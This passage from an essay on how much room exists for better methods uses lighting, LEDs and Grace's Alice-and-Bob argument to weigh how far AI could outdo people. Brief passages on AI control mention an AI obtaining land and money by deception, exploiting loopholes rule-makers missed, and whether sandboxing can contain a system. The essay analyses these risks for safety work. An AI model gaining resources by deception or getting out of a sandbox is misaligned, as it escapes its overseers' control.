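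Grace gives the best reason to doubt that greater intelligence would lead directly to new methods. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Human intelligence on its own produces very little, which Grace describes as "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." Bob can do more because generations shared and saved their discoveries, and because systems such as banking and instant messaging let huge numbers of people work together.

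She concludes that someone twice as intelligent as any other human wouldn't have technology twice as good. They could buy a larger share of the technology that everyone else uses, but they would add almost nothing to the total, even if they contributed twice as much as another person.

This limits how much goal-level headroom a single AI system can use, but it doesn't reduce the headroom itself, which depends on what the methods can do and not on who finds them. Suppose a new method takes 300,000 years of human work to develop. A system that does the work of ten people would need 30,000 years, but 100,000 copies of it would need less than four months if they could divide the work perfectly without ever waiting. The Alice and Bob comparison is therefore a strong objection to stories about one slightly superhuman machine, but a much weaker one to stories about large populations of them.

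AI systems also wouldn't start where Alice did, because they can read much of what people have written. Grace guesses that they would easily beat humans at using this knowledge and at coordinating with one another. But she notes that people also learn by copying habits and by using things that others have made. A factory's owner benefits from the thought that went into its design, even if nobody can explain all of it. An AI system might need similar contact with working factories and the people in them.

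Grace also expects AI systems that are only moderately better than people to contribute their inventions to the common economy rather than keep them private. If they do, people could use those inventions too.

### Experiments, materials and permission

A new method also has to work in practice, and the blue LED shows how long that can take. Red and green LEDs had existed for a long time, but engineers couldn't make white LED lamps without a blue one. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2014), scientists and companies tried for three decades before Isamu Akasaki, Hiroshi Amano and Shuji Nakamura succeeded in the early 1990s. Everyone in the field knew what they wanted, but much of the difficulty was growing good enough crystals, which researchers had to learn to do in the laboratory.

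Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* makes the general version of this objection. A chess program can look many moves ahead because the rules determine what each move does and nothing on the board is hidden. The real world is more complicated, and people often have to act on limited information. Simulating the world accurately takes a lot of real-world data, which more computing power doesn't supply.

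Some of the data already exist, though. AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so its developers didn't have to repeat those experiments. But new experiments still take time, which limits how much a project can be sped up by faster thinking.

For a practical question, it may be more useful to count only the methods an agent could find and use by a certain date, with the resources and permission it is likely to have. The resulting headroom is at least the task-level headroom and at most the full goal-level headroom. In 1965, for example, engineers could develop LED lamps within 50 years but not within five. An economist forecasting the next half-century can therefore expect many more new methods than a general who wants to know what an AI system could do in a war next month.

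Permission is the easiest of these limits for people to control, since they can deny AI systems property and legal rights. An AI system with an excellent design for a bridge still needs someone to give it land and money, unless it can get them by deception.

### Rules that keep a task closed

People rule out many better methods. A marathon runner who took a taxi would finish much sooner, but would be disqualified. Exams, elections, court cases and business have similar restrictions. A factory, for example, is not allowed to save money by dumping its waste in a river. If such rules work, an AI system has to use the permitted methods, and skilled people may already be close to the best possible performance with those.

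This is a good objection where rules are reliably enforced, and it suggests a way to make AI safer. But for most goals, nobody enforces rules about how to achieve them. No law told people to keep using candles, so the inventors of gas and electric lighting didn't have to get around one.

Rules also cover only what the rule-makers thought of. At the University of Texas, a crash counted as a forfeit, and the distant opening move exploited that. A rule-maker can ban such a move after the first match, which may be enough for a class competition but not for an attack on a power grid. A referee might also fail to recognise a method that is strange enough, just as someone from the tenth century could have searched a cool house for hidden ice and overlooked the air conditioner.

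AI developers can try to keep a task closed by running a system in a *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment with few connections to the outside. The aim is to make the real situation resemble logical tic-tac-toe. *Strong uncontainability* considers a case where developers give the system no way to communicate freely with people and get everything else right. It leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence that the sandbox had worked would then be closer to 20% or 80%.

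### A claim that nobody can refute

An opponent can always reply to a sceptic that someone may find a better method, however many the sceptic has examined. No experiment could disprove this, so by itself it gives little reason to expect large improvements. Yudkowsky's definition of a rich domain has a similar weakness if people forecast with it. A domain counts as rich partly because we can't rule things out, so we may call it rich only because we know little about it.

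He intended the idea for safety work, where it makes more sense. An engineer who wrongly assumes that an AI system has no other way to reach its goal may cause a disaster, while one who wrongly assumes that it has another way may only waste some effort. An economist predicting how much AI will add to growth can't just assume that an unknown method exists, and needs evidence to estimate how likely it is.

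Physics can sometimes show how much room for improvement remains. The lumen has a fixed relation to energy, so no lamp can give more than about 683 lumens per watt, and the limit for white light is lower. HumanProgress lists 0.1 lumens per watt for a whale-oil candle and 2.6 for an electric bulb of 1883. Someone who compared those figures with the physical limit would have had good reason to think that lamps could be made much more efficient, but no assurance that anyone would ever do it.

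A further change of method is more believable in a field that has changed methods before than in one that has always used the same method. Britain's lighting, for example, moved from candles to whale oil, gas, kerosene and electricity over three centuries. But writers choose lighting as an example because it changed so much. We can't assume its history is typical without looking at ordinary goals chosen for other reasons, such as keeping dry in the rain, for which people still use umbrellas.

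Evidence can also show that a better method is unlikely. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of turning lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. Chemists know the rules of chemical reactions very precisely and understand the physics behind them, so they can be confident that no mind, however intelligent, will manage it. The article also mentions the *Fermi paradox*, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe. Faster-than-light travel would make the absence of visitors even harder to explain, which is weak evidence that nobody will ever invent it.

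### When the goal itself has little room

Some goals have little room left for improvement, whatever method people use. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the best white LED lamp in 2014 gave just over 300 lumens per watt. The physical limit is 683, so no later lamp can produce even two and a half times as much light from the same power. A superintelligent inventor born in 1800 could have improved lighting thousands of times over, but one born today couldn't improve its energy efficiency nearly as much.

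There isn't much money left to save on lighting either. A household that leaves ten 1,000-lumen bulbs on for five hours a day uses 50,000 lumen-hours. By Nordhaus's estimates, buying that much light took 270 hours of work in 1800 and about 22 seconds in 1992, so free light would save the household only 22 seconds of work a day. Forks may be similar, since a completely different way to eat dinner might not make it much more pleasant.

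We can often find more room for improvement by choosing a wider goal. Efficient lamps help people see at night, and so do night-vision goggles. One reason to see at night is to read, and someone who wants to know what is in a book can listen to a recording in the dark. But if we widen the goal to "a good life", almost nothing will look saturated, and we will learn nothing about lamps. To estimate headroom usefully, we have to specify a goal that someone actually has.

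It also matters whose goal is unmet. When the inventors of the blue LED won the Nobel Prize in 2014, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences estimated that more than 1.5 billion people had no access to an electricity grid. Many of them needed light far more than the household with ten bulbs did. The Academy hoped that LED lamps would help them, because the lamps can run on cheap local solar power. For these people, better light depended mainly on access to a lamp that already existed.
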